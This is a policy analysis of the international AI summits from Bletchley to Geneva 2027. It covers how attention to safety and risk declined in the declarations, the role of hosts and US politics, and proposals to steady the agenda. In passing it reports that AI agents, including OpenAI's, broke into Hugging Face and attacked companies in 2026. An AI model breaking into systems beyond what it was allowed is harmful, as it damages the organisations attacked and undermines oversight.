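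The choice of text matters most for Seoul, where ministers issued a longer statement than the leaders did, with detailed passages on severe risks. If the ministers' statement were counted instead of the leaders', the fall in 2024 would be much smaller. Governments kept writing about severe risks through Seoul and stopped in Paris, though the leaders' text in Seoul already had less on them.

### Why a published count exaggerates the fall

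The Sunil Abraham Project, an Indian online reference site, published a similar comparison that shows much larger changes. It counted words in each summit's "outcome documents" without adjusting for length.

| | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" or "safety", published count | 82 | 38 | 6 | 0 |
| "Safe" or "safety", main declaration alone | 15 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| "Risk", published count | 57 | 26 | 1 | 0 |
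| "Risk", main declaration alone | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The published figures for Paris and New Delhi match a single text exactly. Those for Bletchley and Seoul are three to six times too large to come from the declaration alone, so they must include other documents. According to the Australian government, Seoul had three documents: the leaders' declaration, its annex on safety science and the ministers' statement. The comparison therefore covers multiple documents from the early summits but only one from each later summit.

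The two counting methods give very different results for "safety". Between Bletchley and Paris, references fell by 93% in the published count, while the rate in the main declarations fell by 43%. For "risk" the results are similar, at 98% and 92%. The site also reported an 84.2% drop in safety references from Seoul to Paris, but the drop in the declarations alone is 57% after adjusting for length.

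Pooling documents would be reasonable if the site did it the same way for every summit. India's official list of outcomes has 12 documents, and a fair pool for New Delhi would include the guidance on trusted AI, which probably has something on safety. The site's count of zero for New Delhi is correct for the declaration but doesn't cover the other eleven documents. The site also records no words beginning with "open" in the New Delhi text, although the text includes the phrase "open-source AI applications", so even the counts based on a single text need checking.

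### Did the New Delhi Declaration mention risk?

Two accounts of the New Delhi declaration contradict each other. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, found that it does not use the words "risk" or "safety". AFP, in a report published by Khaleej Times as *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), wrote that it "struck a cautious tone on AI safety risks", from misinformation and surveillance to devastating new pathogens.

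The official text supports CEPA. It contains neither word, and it doesn't mention misinformation, surveillance or pathogens. To support its description, AFP quoted the sentence in which governments said it was important to deepen their understanding of "potential security aspects". The dangers AFP listed were ones people had talked about at the summit or worried about beforehand, but a reader of AFP's report could easily think that 86 governments had warned about engineered diseases.

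AFP was right that the sentence on security is cautious, and governments had begun to use that word for some of what they used to call safety. Counting "secure" and "security" along with "safe" and "safety" allows for this. New Delhi then has 4 uses, including one in a heading, or about 4.5 per 1,000 words, compared with 10.1 for Paris and 20.5 for Seoul. The change of vocabulary explains some of the fall in 2026 but not most of it.

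### What studies of the EU presidency can tell us

The host, date and guest list all changed with every summit, so the four declarations cannot by themselves separate the host's influence from that of the other changes. Studies of the European Union's rotating presidency can compare more cases, and Häge's data alone cover 40 presidencies. He found that the presidency affected how officials divided their meeting time, whereas Alexandrova and Timmermans found no overall effect on what heads of government discussed.

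The contrast may arise because officials work through whatever the chair has scheduled, while leaders also have to discuss whatever has gone wrong that month. If so, a chair can greatly change the preparatory work but has much less influence over what leaders discuss.

An AI summit combines both levels. The host sets the themes and working groups over many months, as an EU presidency does with its working parties, and leaders then attend for a day or two. The EU studies suggest that a host would have a strong effect on the programme and a weaker one on what leaders care about. Neither Häge nor Alexandrova and Timmermans measured whether the change lasts after the chair's term ends, which matters most for this section.

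If the agenda had shifted only because hosts had different priorities, attention to risk should have risen under some hosts and fallen under others. Instead, it fell at each of the three summits after Britain's. Four summits can be ranked in 24 orders, so if each host's emphasis were a matter of luck, a steady decline would happen one time in 24. But Britain started the series to discuss frontier risk, so its summit was always likely to rank highest. The other three can be ranked in six orders, so a steady decline among them would happen by chance one time in six, which is not unusual. The decline is a reason to look for a common cause but doesn't prove there was one.

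Two methods from this research carry over to the summits. Researchers can use the surviving drafts of the Paris and New Delhi texts to roughly repeat Vaznonytė's step-by-step search for excluded subjects. They can also compare the same chair at different times, because India and France have each led more than one international meeting on AI.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the Bletchley summit |
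| December 2023 | India hosts ministers from the Global Partnership on AI in New Delhi |
| 21 May 2024 | Leaders in Seoul look forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France |
| Summer 2024 | France's preparatory groups start work |
| 5 November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the American election |
| January 2025 | Trump takes office and announces the Stargate data-centre project; the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
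| 7 February 2025 | EU officials circulate the Paris statement, with its paragraph on safety in final form |
| 11 February 2025 | France publishes the statement without the United States or Britain |
| 8 February 2026 | The Indian government describes a working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" |
| 10 February 2026 | EU officials circulate a revised New Delhi draft with a section on "Secure and Trusted AI" |
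| 21 February 2026 | India publishes the declaration, with the United States among its signatories |
| June and July 2026 | Washington restricts Anthropic's newest models; OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 9 November 2026 | France convenes governments and companies on frontier risk |

### France chose its subject before the American election

In early 2024, people outside government still expected the French meeting to be about safety. *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic* (2024) described France and South Korea as having signed up to host "global AI safety summits". By 21 May, the leaders in Seoul were calling the French event the AI Action Summit. That was five and a half months before Trump's election and eight months before DeepSeek's model alarmed investors.

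The structure came early too. Singh and Verdier, who led the French and Indian work on governance, reported that their group had met for seven months, so it must have begun around July 2024. France had therefore settled the summit's name and was already organising its five tracks, with safety inside one of them, while Biden was president and his government was helping to launch a network of safety institutes. Later events in Washington cannot explain those choices.

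It is harder to tell how much the host shaped the wording of the statement. The draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February 2025 has the same paragraph on safety as the final text. The covering note lists only "a minor update in the title" since the previous version, which suggests that the rest was settled earlier. The only substantive change after 7 February was in the paragraph on governance. The draft had signatories working "towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", and the published version has them taking note of discussions elsewhere.

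Vice President Vance's speech on 11 February therefore had no effect on the safety paragraph. American pressure before 7 February is possible, but Trump had been in office for only 18 days by then. Such pressure may have removed particular phrases, but France had planned a summit on topics other than safety long before then.

### India's two declarations

India had shown its interest in growth and access before 2025, so this interest was not a response to Trump either. In December 2023, six weeks after Bletchley, it hosted a ministerial meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, where 29 countries agreed a declaration. According to *AI Safety*, the declaration was more "pro-innovation" than Bletchley's and implied that some compromises on safety might be necessary.

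India's 2023 declaration used "safe" as the first adjective in its description of good AI. The same government hosted in the same city in 2026, and that text did not include the word. India's long-standing aims explain the emphasis on development in both texts, but not why "safe" is missing from the later one.

On 8 February 2026 India's government was still using the name "Safe and Trusted AI" for its working group, which an Indian professor had chaired with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs. Two days later the Council of the European Union received a draft marked "revised", in which the section on this subject is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The host was therefore still using "safe" in its own publications when the word had already gone from the text it was negotiating with other governments. This makes it more likely that another government asked for the change, or that Indian officials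 expected one to.

After 10 February, the drafters corrected a few spelling and grammar mistakes in the declaration but made no other significant changes. On 13 February, before the summit opened, the Council of the European Union sent delegations the text that the European Commission would endorse (*Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union*, 2026). DW reported that Modi and Macron both called for safety in their speeches in New Delhi on 19 February, but their officials had already finished the declaration, so the speeches could not affect it.

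India shared the preparation with eleven countries, which co-chaired its working groups. They included France, Japan, Kenya and the next host, Switzerland, which helped lead the group on inclusion. The co-chairs had a say in what each group produced, but India had already chosen the seven subjects.

### The change of government in Washington

The new American government is the most likely reason for the final step in 2026. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement, which mentions safety, the UN and gender equality, but a year later it endorsed the New Delhi text, which mentions none of them. It was also not among the first signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish call or Macron's Paris Call, both of which are about frontier risk.

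The United States gave up nothing by signing the New Delhi declaration. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI a day before India published the declaration, and on the same day the two governments signed a separate one promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation" (Khaleej Times). Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that American support, after the refusal to sign in Paris, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

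The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris declaration and then signed the New Delhi one, but this is weak evidence of the host's influence. The two texts differ in so many ways that nobody can say which difference persuaded the United States. Britain signed even though its objections in Paris applied at least as much to the New Delhi text. Some governments may have been unwilling to stay out of a second declaration in a row.

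The Trump administration also does not object to every discussion of frontier risk. It agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, it joined a pledge to coordinate more closely on "the risks and opportunities" of frontier AI, as Reuters put it in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, published by Japan Today. The administration seems to prefer small groups and bilateral deals to large declarations. That preference affects the AI summits, which seek agreement among about a hundred delegations, more than it affects the G7.

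The change of US administration in January 2025 limited what any host could get the United States to sign. Hosts could still have written a stronger text without American support, since France's summit issued a declaration even though the United States refused to sign it.

### Britain moved too

Hosts were not the only cause of the drift, since Britain also changed its position when it was not hosting. In February 2025, fifteen months after Bletchley, it declined to sign the Paris statement and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A year later it endorsed a declaration that omitted the subject it had founded the summits to discuss.

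Rishi Sunak's Conservatives lost power in Britain in July 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits. Labour ministers kept funding the safety work they inherited, but they talked about growth and security where Sunak had talked about extreme risk. At Macron's meeting in November 2026, Andy Burnham offered the institute's expertise, and his office's account linked cooperation on risk to AI's possible uses in treating cancer and dementia (Libnanews).

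By 2025 Britain itself was not pushing hard for the Bletchley agenda, so it is hard to blame the drift on hosts who cared less about safety than Britain did. Britain could have led a group of governments in asking France to restore the safety institutes to the statement, but there is no public sign that it tried. It objected after the text was finished, by not signing.

The renamed institute kept testing models for biological and cyber risks, but Britain stopped using the summits to persuade other governments that these risks should come first.

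### France in 2025 and France in 2026

France is the closest case to a controlled comparison, because Emmanuel Macron was president throughout. In February 2025 he presided over a summit that focused on investment and reduced safety to three sentences. In November 2026 he convened a meeting on evaluation, incident alerts and the responsibility of developers.

The change was visible by June 2026, when France chaired the G7 in Évian. The leaders held a working lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on the theme "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", according to the Associated Press report in KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). Days earlier, the United States had issued an order against Anthropic that barred foreign nationals from using its most powerful models. Macron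 called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist".

Macron's first concern in Évian was access. Leaders discussed a scheme to let selected countries or companies, called "trusted partners", use the restricted models to improve their cyber defences. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could switch it off at any moment, and he promised more money for French developers in case cooperation failed. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a broader proposal for an international forum with accepted testing standards. Leaders instructed officials to study the effects of frontier AI on financial stability, productivity and jobs, which are economic concerns rather than security risks such as biological weapons.

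By November Macron had gone further. He told *Les Echos* that France was creating the beginnings of a regulation for frontier AI, and he grouped the dangers into threats to children, democratic security and national security, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). The signatories of his Paris Call planned a public repository of test results and agreed to consider a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation (ABC Color). Macron wrote afterwards that he had secured commitments "from everyone" on his three priorities, as quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). He overstated this, since the Americans, the British and the Japanese took part without signing on the day.

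Changing circumstances, rather than a fixed French attitude to safety, can explain both meetings. In early 2025 France wanted investors, and the danger from frontier models was mostly a forecast. By the autumn of 2026 AI agents had attacked real companies, and France had learned that an American order could cut off its access to the best systems. Macron pursued French interests both times, but those interests had changed. This fits what Alexandrova and Timmermans found among EU leaders.

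The comparison is imperfect because the 2026 meeting had about 50 participants and was not part of the summit series, so Macron did not need the agreement of a hundred delegations. He might have found it much harder to get the guests he invited in 2025 to agree to the same text.

### Do longer guest lists weaken the text?

The two declarations with the most signatories also contain the least about risk, but the number of signatories doesn't explain the whole pattern. The Seoul leaders' declaration had the shortest list in the series, with only ten countries and the EU, yet it uses the word "risk" at little more than a third of the rate of Bletchley's, which 28 countries endorsed. At the same summit in Seoul, 27 countries adopted the ministers' much more specific statement.

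Large groups can also agree on the word "safe". In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It passed by consensus, and the Seoul leaders welcomed it. The Assembly has 193 members, more than twice the number of countries that endorsed the 2026 New Delhi declaration, so the number of governments does not explain why that declaration left out the word.

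Which countries sign matters more than how many do. Consensus gives each government a chance to remove wording it dislikes, and in 2026 the government most likely to object to "safety" was the United States, which had been content with the word in 2024. The longer list made the problem worse, because India wanted as many signatures as possible and could not easily ignore a refusal by the country where most leading developers are based. The host decides how much to value a long list. France published its statement without the United States' signature. India might have done the same but apparently preferred a text that the United States, China and Russia would all sign.

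### Competition for investment

Some observers think money changed the agenda. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how technology executives talk about AI, attributes the turn from safety to action to technical breakthroughs, commercial pressure and rivalry with China, which DeepSeek's release intensified. CEPA's Bologa describes the Paris summit as a contest over who could pay for computing power. She puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing below 5%, which helps explain why European leaders were anxious to compete.

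According to Swissinfo's *Macron pede "reação" europeia na cúpula sobre IA de Paris*, Macron described France's €109 billion as the French equivalent of Stargate, for which Trump had announced $500 billion the previous month. The same report said Amazon alone planned to spend over $100 billion in 2025. Macron promised to speed up permits for data centres with the methods France had used to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral.

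Stargate and DeepSeek came eight months after France had named its summit, so they probably raised the size and prominence of the announcements without creating the theme. The rivalry also predated 2025. At Bletchley, governments cited "the acceleration of investment in technology" as one reason why understanding the risks was urgent. Britain used the investment boom to argue for safety, whereas in Paris countries tried to win a share of it.

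Competition did not keep frontier risk off later agendas either, since countries can want both data centres and tests of dangerous models. When Macron convened his meeting on risk in 2026, companies were spending far more on AI than in 2025, and he was still courting the industry.

Investment probably had its largest effect before each summit, when it influenced which governments volunteered to host and what they hoped to gain. South Korea wanted to sell chips, France wanted data centres, and India wanted both foreign capital and a market for its own services. Bologa expects countries that offer computing power, training and finance to set future agendas. On this view, investment is a large part of why the hosts had the aims they did, so it does not really compete with the host as an explanation. It also pushed several hosts in the same direction, which would account for the steady fall in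 the counts.

### Did the safety work move to technical bodies?

Leaders might have stopped writing about safety because they had given the work to specialists. After Bletchley, the British government reported to Parliament on its new safety institute and the Safety Report. Once such projects existed, leaders had less need to repeat the case for them in a declaration.

Governments normally record it when they delegate work, but they did so only at Seoul. The Paris signatories referred nothing to the AI safety institutes, though they supported the UN's panel and dialogue, so it is fair to say that the French summit passed on part of the scientific and diplomatic work. New Delhi's only transfer was to the Trusted AI Commons, which had other purposes.

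Setting risk thresholds could not be delegated, because deciding how much danger is too much is a political choice. Governments did not hand that decision to the institutes or anyone else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a study of possible institutions for frontier AI, described thresholds as a key next step for the summits and the series as a natural place for governments to agree on them.

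The institutes may still have made weak paragraphs easier to accept. An official who knew that colleagues in London or Tokyo were testing the latest models could let a weak paragraph pass without feeling that the work had ended. This would help explain why so few governments objected, but not why hosts wrote weak paragraphs.

### What the host explains

The hosts were responsible for most of the change in subject. France and India each chose their themes, tracks and working groups, and both had signalled their preferences before Trump was elected. The two summits' projects, such as Current AI and the Global AI Impact Commons, would probably not exist if other countries had hosted. Häge's findings support this, since an EU presidency has its clearest effect on how working time is divided.

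The host's influence explains less of why catastrophic risk disappeared from the texts. In Paris the disappearance was largely France's doing, because the safety paragraph was ready early and the United States was not going to sign anyway. In New Delhi, India reduced safety to one theme among seven, but the word itself seems to have been removed to win wide agreement, above all from Washington. No document proves who asked for the removal.

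The hosts' influence does not explain why so few other governments resisted the shift. Britain, the obvious candidate to defend the Bletchley agenda, had a new government with other priorities, and most of the countries that called for control of frontier models in September 2026 had endorsed the New Delhi text without public complaint. Nor does it explain why governments returned to the subject later in 2026, after attacks by AI agents and an American export order that no summit had any part in.

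France therefore had much more freedom than India. It would have lost almost nothing by including a sentence on the safety institutes in the Paris declaration, whereas India might have lost the American signature by including the same sentence in New Delhi.

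## Geneva in 2027 and proposals to steady the agenda

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva. Britain, France and India each put a theme in their summit's title, but the Swiss event, like the one in Seoul, is named only after its city. The summit's theme is in its motto, "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

The Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, chose the summit's motto and two priorities on 12 August 2026, as reported in ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The priorities are AI as a driver of innovation, prosperity and social progress, and the conditions for developing and using AI in a trustworthy and responsible way. Neither mentions frontier AI or severe risks, though the second could cover both.

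A month earlier, the minister in charge, Albert Rösti, had described the second priority as the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", according to NDTV (2026). The August wording omitted "safe" and added "developing". The addition may matter more, because the dangers discussed at Bletchley begin when a company trains a model. But the July wording comes from an English news report and the August wording from French and German reports, so the differences may come only from translation.

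The cabinet also appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. She ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Her job is to help set the summit's themes, bring in senior figures and encourage projects that could come out of the meeting.

### A small budget and a meeting of ministers

The Swiss government expects the summit to cost nearly CHF 6 million. Its officials estimate that Britain spent about CHF 43 million on the Bletchley summit and that France spent €13 million, excluding security, on the Paris summit. These figures come from *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (UVEK and EDA, 2026), a set of draft cabinet papers that the communications and foreign ministries wrote in 2025 and that became public under Switzerland's freedom of information law.

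Inviting ministers instead of presidents and prime ministers saves the most money, because the leaders' security and protocol would have added several million francs. Officials accepted that leaders attract more attention, but thought the difference would be smaller in Switzerland, which has no powerful president to act as host. Rösti still wants to invite the leaders of the four earlier host countries and of Switzerland's neighbours, according to Moneycab's *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung*. He expects ministers who deal with AI to produce "concrete results".

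The Seoul summit gives him some support, because its leaders issued a vague declaration while their ministers wrote the most detailed text on severe risks in the series. But leaders were involved when companies made their promises in 2024, and Geneva will show how much ministers can do mostly by themselves.

The draft budget of December 2025 set aside little money for preparing the content of the summit. Officials planned about five working groups and allowed CHF 85,000 for their meetings, out of a total of CHF 4.9 million before reserves. They also allowed CHF 100,000 for the summit's visual identity and CHF 375,000 for lunches and coffee. The budget leaves out most staff time, so it understates the work on content, and the total has since grown. Still, a group negotiating minimum standards for dangerous models would need more than one meeting in Geneva and a few video calls.

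Companies, universities, foundations and cantons are covering part of the cost. The sponsorship brochure offered those paying at least CHF 250,000 a place on a panel in the official programme and two seats at a dinner for senior guests. The cabinet has since said that sponsors will have no influence over the summit's direction, agenda or political results. The offer doesn't contradict this, since a panel seat gives no say over the declaration, but it does give access that a union or a small campaign group could hardly afford. Critics have complained about company access at every summit except Seoul.

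### What Switzerland wants from the summit

In June 2025 officials gave the cabinet five reasons to host. They wanted to show off Swiss AI research and business, to act as a bridge between rival powers, to strengthen Geneva as a centre of diplomacy, to promote AI as a public good in the service of international law, and to encourage Swiss firms to use more AI.

Switzerland's interest in international law sets it apart from earlier hosts. It is the depositary of the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect people in war, and officials argued that this made Geneva a uniquely suitable place to discuss AI's opportunities and risks. They were mainly concerned with human rights and fairness, and named discriminatory results, opaque decisions, the misuse of sensitive data and the unequal distribution of computing power. They hoped to consolidate guidelines centred on human dignity. They did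 not mention biological weapons or loss of control in this part of their case, and described the safety risks that Sunak had emphasised as being in the foreground "at that time".

Their worry about Geneva's future was more urgent. According to UVEK and EDA, UN headquarters was trying to move work on digital policy to New York, the new American administration's policies were shrinking international organisations, and other countries, "particularly from the Gulf region", were trying to attract such organisations to their own cities. A summit would help Geneva defend its position.

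Switzerland wants its summit to serve a domestic industry and a diplomatic ambition, as France and India did. But its diplomatic ambition depends on international rules and institutions working well, which gives it a stronger reason than most to care what happens after the summit. In July Rösti said he wanted "stable and effective processes for international dialogue".

### How India chose the next host

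Countries volunteer to host, as Switzerland did at Bletchley and again in Paris, but volunteering alone does not settle the choice. In draft papers from June 2025, officials wrote that there was no formal process for choosing a host, though "a kind of troika" had formed between the previous, current and next hosts. By December they wrote that the current host had a say in choosing the next one, so India would decide who held the 2027 summit.

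Other countries also wanted to host the 2027 summit, but the officials did not name them. Swiss diplomats had been in close contact with the Indian organisers since December 2024, two months before Modi publicly offered to host. They helped chair one of India's working groups, planned a joint event at the World Economic Forum in Davos and budgeted CHF 130,000 for the campaign, including CHF 50,000 for a stand at the New Delhi summit. Three weeks before that summit, the final decision was still up to Delhi, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026).

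Countries were therefore competing to host the next summit. India had the main say in the choice, and there were no published criteria. There is no sign that India asked for anything improper in return. But a government hoping to be chosen is badly placed to complain about the host's draft declaration, and Switzerland was in that position the whole time India was settling its themes.

### Minimal regulation or minimum standards

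Rösti favours as little regulation as possible. After the UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he told reporters that it was the UN's task to propose minimal rules and that the industry should mainly set up a system to certify companies for good practice. He also said he would regret it if the risks of AI were the main focus by the end of the summit.

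The incidents do not seem to have changed his mind. In September he told Blick (2026), "I simply don't want to choke off innovation." He argued that too many rules would drive companies away from Switzerland, and that the country's direct democracy could absorb risks without them. He welcomed the recent decisions of large American developers to slow down, since serious damage would also ruin their reputations. According to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz*, he said at the same event that the summit's main aim was to show companies that Switzerland was an attractive place for AI, and that its other aim was progress in international cooperation.

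His argument is reasonable for AI used within Switzerland, where voters can call a referendum on a law about AI in hospitals. It does not work for frontier risk, because Swiss voters have no say over how a Californian company tests its agents. Rösti acknowledged in July that the United States and China had about 90% of the world's AI capacity, and that Washington would not wait for Swiss recommendations. But a small country's lack of power over the developers is also a reason for it to want international rules.

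On 2 October, members of all six parliamentary groups in the National Council, the lower house, asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. They said that being a good host was not enough, and called for more resources and an explicit goal that would lead to verifiable results. Gerhard Andrey, a Green, called extreme risks particularly urgent. Isabelle Chappuis, of the Centre party, also raised automated cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

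Their motions would instruct the government to work at the summit towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, based on the models' capabilities and effects. The government would also have to strengthen Swiss technical infrastructure and support an international network for shared safety standards, independent evaluation and verification. The safety institutes already have such a network, although Switzerland is not a member.

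In a separate motion that went further, the Social Democrat Linda De Ventura and 14 co-signatories wanted the government to use the summit to begin work on a legally binding agreement, as ambitious as possible, to control the severe risks of very capable AI. The government rejected the motion in mid-November, though it partly shared the signatories' concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

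Six days later, on 19 November, the government said it was ready to accept the cross-party motions. It gave no reasons, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*, and the National Council is to vote on the motions next. The two replies suggest that the government will support common standards on extreme risks but does not want to open treaty negotiations in Geneva. This position would be compatible with Rösti's wish for minimal regulation, and it goes well beyond his comments in July.

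Andrey wrote in an Inside IT column on 25 November that the government had "got an appetite" after hesitating at first. He is not a neutral judge of his own motion, but the government's change of position is on record. He suggested that countries could negotiate rules for the largest AI risks in Geneva, as they have done for banking in Basel since the 1970s. He also wanted a Swiss cybersecurity testing institute to examine AI models independently, since their makers now do most of the testing themselves.

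The Basel comparison is useful because the Basel standards for banks are not a treaty. National regulators agree on them and then write them into their own rules, so the government could reject De Ventura's motion and still aim for standards that affect companies. This approach would be harder for AI because almost every country already had a bank regulator when the Basel work began, whereas few have anyone able to test a frontier model.

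Even if the National Council agrees, the motions will bind the Swiss government only once both chambers have passed them, which leaves little time before June. Accepting the motions will not by itself pay for the work either. Their supporters want more resources, but the cabinet decided in 2025 that the summit must not need additional general federal funds.

### A declaration meant to last until 2028

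Rösti wants governments to agree on a joint declaration in Geneva and develop it further at the following year's summit, hosted by the United Arab Emirates. He told Blick that he did not want to promise too much or to negotiate anything unfinished. The plan is modest, but no host has proposed anything like it since Seoul, where ministers set themselves work to finish before the Paris summit.

Much depends on whether the Emirati government wants to continue what Geneva begins. It attended Bletchley, endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks, and was among the first to back the Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier models. Like earlier hosts, it also has commercial interests. It has offered tens of billions of euros for data centres in France, and two Emirati AI developers signed the Seoul commitments. One of them, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi,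 had still not published its safety framework when METR counted in December 2025, though an Emirati host could easily get it to do so.

In 2025, Swiss officials saw Gulf states, including the UAE, as competitors for international organisations. If Switzerland proposes a permanent office for the summits in Geneva, the UAE, as the next host, may want it elsewhere.

### What the Oxford memo proposed

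Velasco and colleagues wrote their proposals in a memo just before the Paris summit, when they expected the agenda to drift. They wanted advanced AI to remain the core subject while each host added its own initiatives. The table lists the main proposals, the drawbacks acknowledged in the memo, and the situation in late 2026.

| Element | Proposal | Intended benefit | Cost | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
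| Choosing hosts | A core group votes on bids two years ahead, with regions taking turns | Committed hosts with time to prepare | Favours rich countries and can cause political tension | Current host has the main say |
| Agenda | Three consecutive hosts (a troika) share a multi-year plan | Subjects carry over | Less freedom to respond to events; the largest country may dominate | Hosts cooperate without a shared plan |
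| Staff | A small team stays on across several summits | Records, routine and follow-up | Needs continuing money and coordination | No standing team |
| Participation | One track for a core group on advanced AI, another for a wider group on public benefits | Protects the original subject without excluding others | Looks exclusive; hard to agree who belongs | Host decides |
| Timing | Yearly summits with a smaller meeting in between | Regular checks on earlier promises | Can create two classes of participant | Sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva |

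Under the memo's timetable, governments also had six months to name hosts for the next three summits and begin setting up a secretariat, and a year to introduce the shared planning and handover procedures. They did not meet it. When the first six months ended, India was confirmed as a host and Switzerland was still campaigning to be one.

Of these proposals, the small team is the easiest to adopt. Its staff would keep a list of promises, check who had kept them and pass the files to the next host, who could still choose the themes. Velasco and colleagues proposed a few permanent staff working alongside a team appointed by each host. They preferred this to a fully independent secretariat, which would be hard to negotiate and might lose some countries' trust. China, for example, might distrust a secretariat run by the OECD because it is not a member. The small team would need funding every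 year, including years when the host did not want old promises raised.

The two tracks would most directly protect frontier risk's place on the agenda. The core group would set the agenda for the advanced AI track through a steering committee, and governments would focus their joint declarations on that track. The host would control the other track. The provisional core group had 15 countries and the EU: the ten countries that signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. Leading AI companies would also join, possibly as observers.

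Under the hosting proposal, only the core members on that list could bid. Switzerland is not among them, so it could not have hosted in 2027 unless the group had admitted it. Yet the memo also recommended neutral venues, because the major AI powers are more likely to attend summits there. The list includes no country in Africa or Latin America either, so if regions took turns hosting, neither would have a candidate.

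The memo also leaves open what would happen if the steering committee wanted progress on risk thresholds and the host did not. The committee would set the agenda for advanced AI, but hosts would keep "final authority over their summit's deliverables". If that authority let a host refuse, France could have produced the same statement in 2025 under this arrangement. If it did not, a host government might see little reason to pay for the summit.

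### Would leaders lose interest?

This drawback worried Velasco and colleagues most, because they credited the hosts' freedom with attracting leaders. But they acknowledged that the early summits' success might have owed more to determined leaders such as Sunak and Macron than to the loose rules.

The later record is mixed. Paris and New Delhi, where the hosts designed the agendas freely, drew many leaders, which supports the worry. But those leaders produced weak texts on frontier risk, so their attendance was not enough to achieve the memo's purpose. In November 2026 eight foreign leaders joined Macron's meeting on frontier risk, the subject that hosts had supposedly needed freedom to move away from. They came because events had made them interested in it. However, Macron chose the theme himself, so his meeting does not show that leaders would come to one planned by a committee.

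Switzerland has given up on a leaders' summit and is inviting ministers from most countries instead. It could accept a fixed subject for part of the programme with less risk, because this would not take up leaders' time. Geneva is therefore a better place than Paris to try the idea.

### Hosts have worked together, and the themes still changed

Some of what the memo recommended had already happened informally. Here are the three countries that would have formed the troika for each summit.

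| Summit | Previous host | Current host | Next host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 2024 | Britain | South Korea | France |
| Paris, 2025 | South Korea | France | India |
| New Delhi, 2026 | France | India | Switzerland |
| Geneva, 2027 | India | Switzerland | United Arab Emirates |

Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, where the agenda widened with Sunak's agreement. India co-chaired the Paris summit and took part in all five preparatory groups, but left "safety" out of its own declaration a year later. In 2026 France and Switzerland, the previous and next hosts, each co-chaired one of the New Delhi working groups. This was the closest the series had come to a full troika of previous, current and next hosts, but the resulting declaration had the least about risk of any in the series.

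Hosts that worked together passed on contacts and practical experience but not the subject of the summit, partly because each had its own reasons to want a new subject or to keep quiet about a change. The next host also tends to need the current host's goodwill, as Switzerland did.

The table also shows that a troika includes only one past host, a further weakness, so Britain would have left the group after Seoul. Geneva's troika would consist of India, Switzerland and the UAE, and would naturally protect India's earlier work on access and diffusion. Because a troika steadies whatever agenda it inherits, governments that want frontier risk back at the centre would need to put it there before they start protecting continuity.

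All of this tests cooperation between hosts, but nobody has yet tried the shared plan. The closest precedent is the list of tasks left over from Seoul. Companies had a fixed date and a public audience, and most published something. Governments had a looser ambition to develop thresholds before Paris, and they let it drop. This suggests that a plan needs specific dates and staff whose job is to follow up on them, since a troika without staff could easily forget its plan too.

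GovAI proposed keeping the summits on the same subject through the choice of partner hosts. Dennis and colleagues suggested pairing a country that is home to frontier companies with one that is not, and choosing hosts two summits ahead, as Britain had done at Bletchley. Seoul and Paris roughly fit the first idea, with Britain paired with South Korea and France with India, but both summits gave less attention to risk. The pairing also depends on a few countries, above all the United States, whose government told the New Delhi summit that it rejected global governance of AI.

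### The G20, the EU and the climate conferences

The hosts' "kind of troika" resembles the one in the G20, the group of large economies, where past, current and future presidencies work together without a permanent secretariat. The presidencies share knowledge, but each host sets its own priorities, which is why Andy Burnham can promise to put AI at the forefront when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 also has a fixed membership, clearly expects leaders to attend, and draws on the OECD's expertise, though the OECD's role is controversial. If the AI summits adopted only the troika, they would be copying the weakest part of the G20's arrangement.

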